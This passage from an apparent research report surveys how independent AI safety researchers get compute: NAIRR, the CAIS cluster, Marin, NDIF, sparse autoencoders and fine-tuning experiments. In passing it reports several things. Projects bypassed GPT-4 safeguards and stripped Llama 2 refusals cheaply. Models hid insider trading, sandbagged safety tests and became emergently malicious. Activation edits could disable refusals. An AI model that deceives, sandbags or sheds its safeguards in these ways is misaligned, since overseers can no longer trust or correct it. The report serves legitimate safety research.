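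Researchers also depend on government for salaries, which NAIRR doesn't provide. If grants are cut, a safety group could have a generous compute allocation and nobody to use it. Government Executive reports that NSF's mass cancellation of grants, which began in April 2025, included work on detecting deepfakes. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, but *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

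The published rules give little guidance on experiments that create dangerous models. NAIRR asks applicants to declare export-controlled code and sensitive data, and UKRI scores how they plan to handle ethical risks. Under both sets of rules, it is unclear whether a researcher may, for example, remove a model's safeguards to measure how much it knows about weapons. NAIRR also requires projects to share their results openly, which is good for independent research but could conflict with the need to keep such a model's weights private. A researcher planning such work should get written agreement from the computing center before applying, since a refusal after the award could use up months of a 12-month allocation.

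## What do nonprofit clusters and donated chips provide?

A charity with its own chips can reserve them for AI safety and write its own rules for risky experiments. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, set up a free cluster for AI safety research, with 256 A100s and a dedicated support team. Donors have also given chips to projects with broader aims, and one project recently used such a gift to pre-train a 535-billion-parameter model.

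### The cluster built for safety research

If each A100 counts as half an H100, the CAIS cluster is equivalent to 128 H100s. A project using the whole cluster could pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in under five days. Two servers with eight A100s each have enough memory to hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, the servers exchange data at 1,600 gigabits a second, fast enough to train one model across many of them.

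CAIS lists 16 professors among its users, at universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. An equal split would give each professor's group 16 A100s, or about 70,000 H100-hours a year. That is about 19 times the estimated average NAIRR award and would cover almost five of those pre-training runs. Actual shares are probably much smaller, because the list of professors is incomplete, CAIS's own researchers also use the cluster, and no shared machine is busy all the time.

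CAIS also lists about 50 projects that used the cluster. They include a method for bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, a lie detector for language models, and an assessment of GPT models that won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. This is a good record for a cluster of that size, but the list doesn't show how much of the work needed a cluster. In one project, researchers almost eliminated Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests on a budget of a few hundred dollars, which a very small grant could have covered.

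Getting access has become difficult. In spring 2025, CAIS wasn't taking applications and explained on its application form that limited capacity meant places were mainly for professors. By September 2025, it was accepting new outside users only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. CAIS doesn't seem to have announced wider access since, though its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, still featured the cluster in June 2026. A new researcher without a Schmidt grant can't count on using it.

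### Marin's donated chips

Marin is a project that develops language models in public. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit that aims to give academics access to the most advanced AI.

The project's early models ran on chips lent by Google. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls starting a 32-billion-parameter model on spare chips that Google could take back at short notice. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the run going on most days. Marin reports that training became unstable between about steps 70,000 and 80,000. The team had to change the model's design partway through and eventually moved the run to a more reliable set of chips.

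In 2026 the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave Marin the compute for a far larger run. The run used 768 GB200s, chips of the same generation as the B200, hosted by the cloud company CoreWeave. Training began in August on a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave 1 December as the planned end of pre-training. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that the run finished on 5 November, almost four weeks early.

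The model trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times as much as Covenant-72B and 40% as much as Apertus. This compute equals about 1.7 million H100-hours, which is more than the largest award in Britain's 2026 open call and would cost $5.1 million at the late-November price. Renting the chips Marin used would probably have cost more, since 768 chips for 11 weeks come to about $8.9 million at the B200 price that Cruz quoted.

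Marin published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts many kinds of text. The forecast extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller. Two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had finished within 1% of their forecast loss. In early September, about two weeks into training, Hall reported that the new run was matching its predictions, but that doesn't show how the finished model did. The forecast and the log are public, so outsiders can compare them.

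Open Athena called the forecast a lower bound because the team planned to keep improving the model during training, and the team did change the data mix partway through. Beating the forecast could reflect those improvements, so it would be weaker evidence of Marin's ability to predict large models than a close match in an unchanged run.

A pre-trained model also needs fine-tuning before it is a good subject for much safety research. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes open-source reinforcement learning software as immature and good public data for it as scarce. Marin has finished fine-tuning Snowball, a smaller model with 67 billion parameters. By Marin's own tests, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

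### What an open log adds to the weights

Researchers who have only a model's weights can find a behavior and study the mechanism behind it, but they can't see how training produced it. Marin releases its checkpoints, code and data recipe as well as its weights. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call this an "open lab", in which the public can follow the whole scientific process behind a model.

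Suppose a safety researcher finds that the model flatters users and wants to know why. As with Covenant-72B, the researcher can use the checkpoints to find roughly when the behavior began. Marin's log records what else happened around that time, such as a new data mix or the switch from 4,000-token to 16,000-token texts. The researcher can then search the data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team combined 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and test answers, and sorted the rest by topic and quality. The code for each step is public.

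A coincidence in the log doesn't prove a cause, so the researcher could test a suspected cause by returning to a checkpoint from before the change, removing the suspect data and continuing training. Repeating 1% of the 535-billion-parameter run this way would take about 17,000 H100-hours, or $51,000. At 16 bytes per parameter, it would also need at least 107 H100s at once just to have enough memory. The same test on Snowball, which has only 2 billion active parameters, would take about 830 H100-hours on two servers with eight H100s each and cost $2,500. Mixture-of-experts models often use chips inefficiently, so real costs could be a few times higher, but a small research group could still afford the test on Snowball.

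Held's team ran just over 1,000 of Marin's smaller experiments with different mixtures of data to find out which improve benchmark scores, and published the results. Safety researchers could use the same method to see which data makes a model more or less honest, although such small models may not show the most concerning behaviors.

The public record also includes failures, described in enough detail to help other groups avoid them. For example, Dial reports that one part of the model trained normally until the team raised that part's learning rate by 20%. The largest spike in its gradients then rose from about 6 times the median to about 60 times.

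### University clusters, grants and credits

Several other schemes give researchers chips or the money to rent them, usually on a smaller scale than Marin's gift.

- **University clusters.** Empire AI, a consortium of universities in New York State, began in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money. Its first machine opened with 96 H100s. It serves its members' research in every field, so a safety researcher needs a post at a member institution. Stanford has its own cluster, Marlowe, which gives much of its capacity to one project at a time. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* reports that a single training project used 192 H100s. With that many chips, the 7-billion-parameter run would take just over three days.
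- **A cluster for chosen groups.** In 2022 the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $1.4 million to Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit, to build and maintain a cluster for two safety groups at Berkeley. This arrangement gives the chosen groups reliable access but does nothing for anyone else.
- **Fellowships.** MATS, a training program for safety researchers, has offered about $12,000 of compute for a 12-week project, enough for roughly 4,000 H100-hours. Anthropic's fellowship has offered about $15,000 a month. That would keep seven H100s running constantly, but Anthropic selects the fellows and its staff supervise them.
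- **Cloud credits.** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, launched a grant program called the Alignment Project in 2025. It offered up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits alongside its grants.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with research spaces called Nodes in San Francisco and Berlin, wants researchers to own their hardware. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* invited applications by 31 October 2026 for grants to build small local clusters, ideally ones that ordinary people could run at home. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, and review takes about three months. Even the top of that range is below the $130,000 price that Khandelwal and colleagues gave for a machine with four H100s, so the grants are better suited to designing cheap systems than to supplying a research group with data-center chips.

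Foresight argues that renting compute exposes researchers' data, leaves them vulnerable to rising prices, and lets a cloud company or government cut them off. The argument is strongest for experiments with dangerous models or secret test questions. But Foresight also suggests owners could cover their costs by selling idle time through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Processing strangers' requests on the same hardware would weaken the security advantage unless owners kept this work carefully separate from their research.

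### Who controls the chips

Donors can take back donated chips when they need them. Google's spare chips came with that condition, which contributed to the trouble with Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. The Huang gift was more dependable, and CoreWeave delivered the chips several weeks early. But Open Athena's announcement doesn't cover the terms of the gift or what would happen if the foundation didn't renew it.

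The gift still affected the research. Marin had built its software for Google's chips and had to adapt it to Nvidia's before the run could start. Dial writes that the goal was the best possible model by December, so the team asked every week whether speeding up the software further would be worth the delay. The team also stayed close to designs that had worked before, because a failed run would have used up most of the available time. These choices were sensible, but a deadline like this discourages risky experiments.

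Many donors also have a commercial interest. Google and Amazon both sell AI models and rent out their chips, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Nvidia benefits when researchers build their software around its products. There is no evidence that any of these companies interfered with the projects described here, and a company can gain goodwill from a gift without asking for anything more. The conflict of interest is most dangerous when a researcher wants to publish a serious flaw in the donor's own model and needs the donor's chips for the next project. Marin's public logs offer some protection, because outsiders would notice if the team dropped an experiment.

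Charities can also restrict research. CAIS decides who uses its cluster, and Schmidt Sciences also has a say in admitting new outside users. Foresight favors applicants who will work at its Nodes in person and requires grantees to publish their code, data and outputs. The publication requirement could rule out an experiment that produces a dangerous model. But Foresight usually pays the grant in one lump sum, so a researcher who buys a machine with it can keep working if Foresight later loses interest.

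### A shared cluster or cash

A funder that wants to help many safety researchers can give them time on a shared cluster or money to rent chips. Whether a cluster is the better choice depends heavily on how busy it is. Renting four H100s costs $11.80 an hour at the late-November price, so buying the $130,000 machine pays off after about 15 months of constant use, not counting electricity and repairs. If one group uses the machine 30% of the time, it takes over four years to pay off. Several groups with different schedules could keep it much busier.

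Support staff are the other main advantage. Khandelwal and colleagues sped up training by an average of 4.3 times just by finding better software settings, and few small groups have an engineer who can do this. Renting 128 H100s, roughly equivalent to the CAIS cluster, would cost $3.3 million a year. An engineer who doubled the speed of half the jobs would save far more than their salary. Hall's account of the 32-billion-parameter run shows how much work a large run can create for one person. Marin had ten full-time staff by the time it trained the 535-billion-parameter model.

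But clusters become outdated. By rated speed, five servers with eight B200s each now outperform all 256 of CAIS's A100s. The A100s still have more total memory, which makes them useful for holding large models, but they use more electricity for the same work. A researcher with cash can rent newer chips, or spend the money on a salary if the project needs one.

*Just Compute*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a charity that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and give researchers time on them. One commenter asked why the same organization should choose projects and run a data center, and why researchers would prefer its credits to dollars. Another replied that already owning chips would protect the charity if chip time became much more valuable. The 40% rise in H100 rental prices earlier in 2026 supports this, since a fixed cash grant would have bought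 29% less compute afterward.

The proposal's author conceded that running a data center would probably involve too much overhead. The author's hope that buying chips would slow the leading companies by leaving fewer for them also seems unrealistic. At $32,500 per H100, the price implied by the four-chip machine, $1 billion would buy about 31,000 chips, less than 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

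A charity could get most of the price protection by reserving cloud chips for a year or two at a fixed rate. It could hire engineers to help its users and leave the buildings, repairs and ageing hardware to the cloud company. It would lose money if rents fell, and the cloud company might also sell AI models. Another commenter on the proposal objected that donors would rather support their favorite research than a mixture. The reply was that most large donors lack the time or expertise to choose projects themselves. If so, such a fund could attract these donors, but its small staff would then decide which safety questions many outside researchers could afford to study.

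## Can outsiders study the internals of large models?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, takes far less computation than pre-training. It mainly requires memory, because researchers have to load the whole model to study it. One server with enough memory can serve many research groups if they have a way to share it.

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, or at least access to a machine that holds them. They need to read activations (the model's intermediate results) at the layers they choose. They also need to change activations and see how the output changes, because reading an activation can show that it accompanies a behavior but not whether it helps cause that behavior. Companies that sell a model's output over the internet normally offer none of this access.

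Outsiders have mostly studied small models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, not far above guessing. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model was 2.7 times the size of the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Better open-weight models were available for much of that time, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think hardware and engineering problems may explain part of the gap.

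### Running an experiment on a shared copy

To reduce those problems, the same team built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service run from Northeastern University in Boston. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared servers, and researchers use them through a programming library called NNsight.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which activations tell a model what landmark a sentence is about. In activation patching, a standard method, they copy an activation from one text into another. The researcher gives the model two unfinished sentences, one about the city where the Colosseum is and one about the city where the Louvre is. They then copy the activation for "Colosseum" at an early layer over the one for "Louvre". If the model now completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome", the copied activation carried the information that decided the answer. With NDIF, the experiment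 has six steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python on an ordinary laptop. NNsight downloads a description of the model's layers and their sizes, but not the weights.
2. NNsight records each instruction without carrying it out. Here, the instructions are to copy one activation over another and save the model's answer.
3. NNsight turns the record into an intervention graph, a diagram of the operations and the order they depend on. Some links in the graph take a value out of the model, and others put a changed value back in. The graph can't contain loops, so a change can't affect the value used to calculate it.
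4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which puts it in a queue for the right model.
5. The server runs the model on the two sentences. When it reaches a point marked in the graph, it carries out the researcher's operations and then continues.
6. The server sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

Researchers can also calculate gradients or train small add-ons to the model this way. They can combine many steps into one request, which avoids sending intermediate results back and forth.

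Many people can share one copy of a model because each experiment changes the activations only during its own run and leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic has an internal tool called Garçon for similar work, but it lets researchers run any code on the model, so each user needs a separate copy for safety.

Sharing a model works well because interpretability researchers spend most of their time writing code and studying results. NDIF took 2.4 seconds to run an activation-patching test on 32 short texts with Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. A researcher running 200 of these tests a day would use the model for eight minutes, so one copy could in principle serve about 180 such researchers.

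Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same test directly on a machine with four H100s:

| Model | Own machine: loading | Own machine: test | NDIF: setup | NDIF: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.6 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

NDIF saves time only because the researcher doesn't have to load the model. The test itself is slower on NDIF because the request travels over the internet. A researcher with their own machine can load the model once and then run many tests, so their machine would be faster overall after about 27 tests on the larger OPT model or 114 on Llama. NDIF's main advantage is that the researcher doesn't need four H100s.

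The time in the table also excludes waiting for other users. In a simulation with up to 100 people using a small model at once, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. NDIF was still much faster than the volunteer network Petals at experiments that change activations, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer and back.

### What NDIF can hold

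NDIF uses part of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. An unofficial copy of NDIF's front page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each. The A40 is an older chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists eight of these H200 servers and 100 of the A40 servers in all of Delta, so NDIF uses only a small part of the machine. Renting an equivalent H200 server for a full year would cost about $480,000 at the late-November price, which is modest for a national service but would be hard for a single safety group to pay.

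The same front page lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", which presumably means they are loaded and ready. It lists the 405-billion-parameter version and DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, as "warm", so users probably have to wait for them to load. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also offers gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and says users can request other models, including training checkpoints.

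This is how much of the H200 server's 1,128 gigabytes of memory would remain after loading different models:

| Model | Bits per parameter | Weights | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 141 GB | 987 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 318 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 671 GB | 457 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 1,342 GB | Doesn't fit |
| A trillion-parameter model | 8 | 1,000 GB | 128 GB |
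| A trillion-parameter model | 16 | 2,000 GB | Doesn't fit |

AI-HPC's *Inference Setup on 8x H200*, an engineering guide, calls Llama 405B a tight fit. Saving the output of all 126 layers takes about 4.1 megabytes per token, which would fill the 318 gigabytes left after loading the model in about 77,000 tokens, even if nothing else used that memory. Researchers usually save the output of only a few layers or calculate a summary on the server. The server also can't hold Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1 at the same time, which may be why neither is always loaded.

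At 16 bits, the software would have to divide a trillion-parameter model between two such servers. Bau (2024) wrote in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that models above about 100 billion parameters were already beyond most academics in practice. Bau leads NDIF, so he has a reason to emphasize the problem, but the memory figures support his claim. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves the memory they need. DeepSeek released R1 at 8 bits, so storing it that way loses nothing, but rounding a model released at 16 bits changes it slightly and could affect the findings.

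On its front page, NDIF reports more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight, but its publications page lists 32. For many of the others, researchers probably ran NNsight on their own hardware. Either count is respectable for a service with so few chips. But NDIF's *The Fabric* limits use of the federally funded hardware to people with an American affiliation or collaborator.

### A European trial

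Researchers at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested whether Europe could have its own version of NDIF. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week trial in May and June 2025 with 16 researchers from seven countries. The trial used NDIF's software on a server with eight A6000s, workstation chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and took up five of the chips.

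The system worked reasonably well, though it crashed occasionally. It received over 700 requests on its busiest day. It couldn't put two models on one chip, so GPT-2 small, whose weights take up about a quarter of a gigabyte, occupied a whole 48-gigabyte chip. Downloading activations sometimes took 30 minutes. At 60 megabits a second, that is enough time to download 13.5 gigabytes, or every layer's output from the 70-billion-parameter model for only about 10,000 tokens. Analyzing activations on the server would avoid most of that wait.

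About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that the service saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and another third estimated 30% to 50%. Few users gave feedback, so these figures are weak evidence, and the usage records may be more informative. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion-parameter one. Easier access to large models doesn't guarantee that researchers will study them. Small models respond faster, and many published methods and results are for them.

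Heithoff and colleagues also tried the software on a university supercomputer, where the usual time limit on jobs meant they couldn't keep a model permanently available. Research clouds would have to set aside servers for this, as Delta does. The Ansbach server was due to stay open to selected users, and the team was negotiating for access to H200s.

### Breaking activations into features

Activations are hard to understand even for researchers who have access to them. A single neuron, one of the numbers in an activation, often responds to several unrelated subjects. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread across many neurons. These patterns are called features, and a sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to separate them.

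*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the formula for its first half, the encoder. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Dc + a

Here x is the activation, and c is a much longer list with one number for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. M, b, D and a are values the autoencoder learns, and x̂ is its attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training rewards an accurate copy but penalizes using many features at once, so each activation is represented by a few active features. A researcher can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, guess what it represents, and test the guess by turning the feature up or down. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives the example of "pirate" features that make a model answer like a pirate.

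Training one autoencoder is fairly cheap. Gemma 3 27B, Google's 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, has 5,376 numbers in each layer's output, so an autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 176 million parameters (2 × 5,376 × 16,384). Training it on 4 billion tokens would take about 3 H100-hours of arithmetic, and running Gemma on the same text would take up to 150 more. The total cost is about $450, but it could be higher if reading the data slows the chips down.

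Covering the whole model takes far more compute and storage. Gemma has 62 layers, and interpretability researchers often want an autoencoder at three points in each layer, or 186 in total. Together, these autoencoders would have 33 billion parameters, more than Gemma has. Nobody knows in advance how many features an autoencoder should have, so developers train several versions at each point. Saving the activations avoids running Gemma again for every version, but the activations for 4 billion tokens would take 8 petabytes (8 million gigabytes). Delta has 10 petabytes of storage for all its users.

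### Tools that a company pays for once

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) said in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set of autoencoders was limiting research outside industry. Their team at Google DeepMind trained autoencoders for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and for some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version, and let anyone download them. This used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024). Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so the autoencoders took about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 45,000 H100-hours. That would cost $133,000 at the late-November price and is about 12 times the estimated average NAIRR award.

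The second version, released in December 2025, covers every layer of Gemma 3 in all its sizes, up to 27 billion parameters. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The stored data is 11 times Delta's total storage. The second version also includes transcoders, which imitate the calculation inside part of a layer and help researchers trace how one feature leads to another.

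Outsiders can use trained autoencoders on much cheaper hardware than it takes to train them. Gemma 3 27B and one small autoencoder fit on a single H100. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Google's autoencoders at every layer of this model to test whether the standard descriptions of features still apply when a text changes language, script or wording. This is a useful check on Google's tools, and few academics could have afforded it if they had needed to train the autoencoders first.

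The company still decides which models outsiders can study this way, because an autoencoder works properly only on the model it was trained for or a close relative. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no known public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has since widened the choice by providing autoencoders for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, including mixture-of-experts models.

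Even these large sets don't identify everything a model represents. In May 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Claude could name every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them. The company said that finding all the features with its methods would take far more compute than it took to train the model.

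No published work seems to have overturned that judgment for a large model. Researchers have reduced the cost. *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, trains one autoencoder for each group of layers instead of one for each layer. More importantly, outsiders can now download a partial set of features for free. A partial set is often enough to study a particular behavior, but it can't prove that a model has no hidden goal, because the relevant feature may be missing.

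### What outsiders have found

Some of the most useful safety results don't need autoencoders. In 2025, Apollo Research, an independent safety organization in London, tested whether it could detect deception by Llama 3.3 70B from the model's activations. Apollo trained a probe, a simple formula that turns an activation into a score, on examples of honest and deceptive answers. It then tested the probe in new situations, including one where the model hides insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a safety test. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

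Like Covenant-72B, the model fits on two H200s, and training the probe takes almost no compute. Apollo Research still considered the method too weak to be a reliable defense. The researchers had set up situations where the model would deceive, and a probe might partly be detecting the topic of deception rather than the intention to deceive. Even so, the study tested a safety method directly on a fairly large model, at a price many outsiders could afford.

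Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found in 2025 that simple probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. Two other studies question how much the expensive tools add. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared autoencoders with the model's own neurons in models of up to 9 billion parameters and found the neurons nearly as interpretable. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined models of up to 27 billion parameters from three families and concluded that many transcoder features are single neurons "in disguise". Anyone who has a model's weights also has its neurons, so if these findings hold for larger models, researchers may be able to study those models without waiting for a company to release tools.

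DeepSeek-R1 seems to be the largest open-weight model whose internals outsiders have clearly studied. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose investors include Anthropic, released autoencoders for it in April 2025. The company found that changing features had little effect until the model had written the stock phrase that usually starts its reasoning. Turning a feature up too far could make the model return to its normal behavior. Renting a server that can hold R1 at 8 bits costs about $1,300 a day. Larger models have been available since July 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so someone may have done similar work on one of them.

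### What remains closed

NDIF can't load a model whose developer keeps the weights private, so it doesn't give outsiders access to the internals of the strongest company models. Apart from a few assessors whom the companies choose, outside researchers can only study open-weight models and hope that their findings also apply to closed ones.

Bau proposed a compromise in which a company or a neutral organization would host a closed model and let researchers experiment on it through NNsight. To prevent theft, the host would limit how much data could leave the server. For example, if all users together could download only 1 megabit a second, copying a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter would take six months, giving the host plenty of time to notice.

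Such a strict limit would also prevent researchers from downloading many activations, so they would have to do nearly all their analysis on the server. The company would still face other risks. A researcher who can change a model's activations may be able to turn off its refusals of dangerous requests, and the findings could reveal trade secrets or embarrassing flaws. The host would have to monitor experiments without letting the company veto what researchers publish. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encouraged companies to offer this kind of access, but no leading company seems to have offered it to outside researchers in general for its best models.

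## Can outsiders run training experiments that matter for safety?

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further to test what causes a behavior. A researcher can train two copies of a model on different data and see whether only one starts to misbehave. Published experiments of this kind range from fine-tuning runs that cost a few dollars to a pre-training project with a $476,000 compute contract.

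### What LoRA saves

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Models keep most of their weights in matrices, which are grids of numbers. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses this formula:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA is the same size as W. The number r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only A and B. A low rank restricts the correction to a few patterns, and at rank 1 the correction can push the layer's output along only one direction.

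A matrix with 5,120 rows and columns has 26 million weights. At rank 32, A and B together have 32 × (5,120 + 5,120), or about 328,000 weights, which is 1.25% as many. If LoRA added the same proportion throughout a 32-billion-parameter model, training the added weights would take about 6 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen weights take 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, so the job just fits on an 80-gigabyte H100.

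LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. Training still has to pass the error signal back through the frozen weights, but it skips calculating updates for them, so it takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues, led from the nonprofit Truthful AI, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They needed no GPUs of their own, because OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service and runs it on its own machines.

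The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked to show interesting behavior, but 6% on 48 they had chosen in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code.

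Turner and colleagues soon reproduced emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters, using datasets of harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, even with a single rank-1 correction. These experiments are very cheap. The runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which used rank-32 LoRA and 4,100 examples, each took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or similar chip. At the late-November prices, each run would cost between $1 and $9.

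Later work suggests that the effect is less robust, at least with insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, training each on both secure and insecure code, and repeated nearly all the runs with a second random seed. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned on both seeds. Three others did so on one seed. But all 12 models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice instead.

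Results also depend on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 models trained with LoRA, the rate of broad misalignment among coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Higher ranks behaved more like full fine-tuning, which showed little broad misalignment. A researcher who used only rank-1 LoRA, which takes the least compute, could therefore mistake a side effect of the method for a general property of models.

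Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. They couldn't test early stopping on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service returned only the finished model. They lowered the learning rate instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

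The paper doesn't specify the hardware, but even the largest run needn't have been expensive. That run trained DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. If the 5,400 training examples averaged 500 tokens, the arithmetic would take one H100 about 17 minutes. Holding the model in memory at 16 bits takes two servers with eight H200s each, which rent for about $110 an hour. A small grant could pay for many such runs if the researchers can get the software working.

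### A safety method developed on two chips

Outsiders can also use small models to develop safety methods. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and training them to reason better can weaken their earlier safety training. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used a model's own answers to restore it. Their method has three steps:

1. They give the model harmful requests with an added instruction that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and a refusal. It also answers harmless requests in the normal way.
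2. A second model, Llama Guard 3, removes any answers it considers unsafe.
3. They fine-tune the original model on the remaining answers with LoRA, leaving out the added instruction. The model learns to refuse harmful requests without it.

The team, from the Korean university KAIST, the games company KRAFTON and the University of California, Berkeley, ran every experiment on two H100 GPUs. A Korean government program that supports GPU use helped fund the work. The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, harmful responses on the HarmBench test fell from 38% to 10%, while average scores on reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

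For the smallest model, generating the data and training took 3.05 hours, or about $18 of chip time. Reinforcement learning took 21.3 hours and cost about $126, and it gave slightly better reasoning but worse safety. The cheaper method let the team test many more models and variations than reinforcement learning would have.

However, Llama Guard 3 also graded the answers on HarmBench and two other safety tests. The models could have learned to satisfy this grader, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Lee and colleagues tested only single requests, and a model that refuses those might still cause harm during a long task.

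### Training models from the start

Fine-tuning can't show what would have happened if a model had never seen certain text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological weapons before pre-training. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to protect open-weight models, whose users can easily remove safeguards added after pre-training, usually with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

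The first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. In the stricter version, the team removed all of them, about 8% of the pre-training data. In the other version, the team used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage of training and put some back. The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

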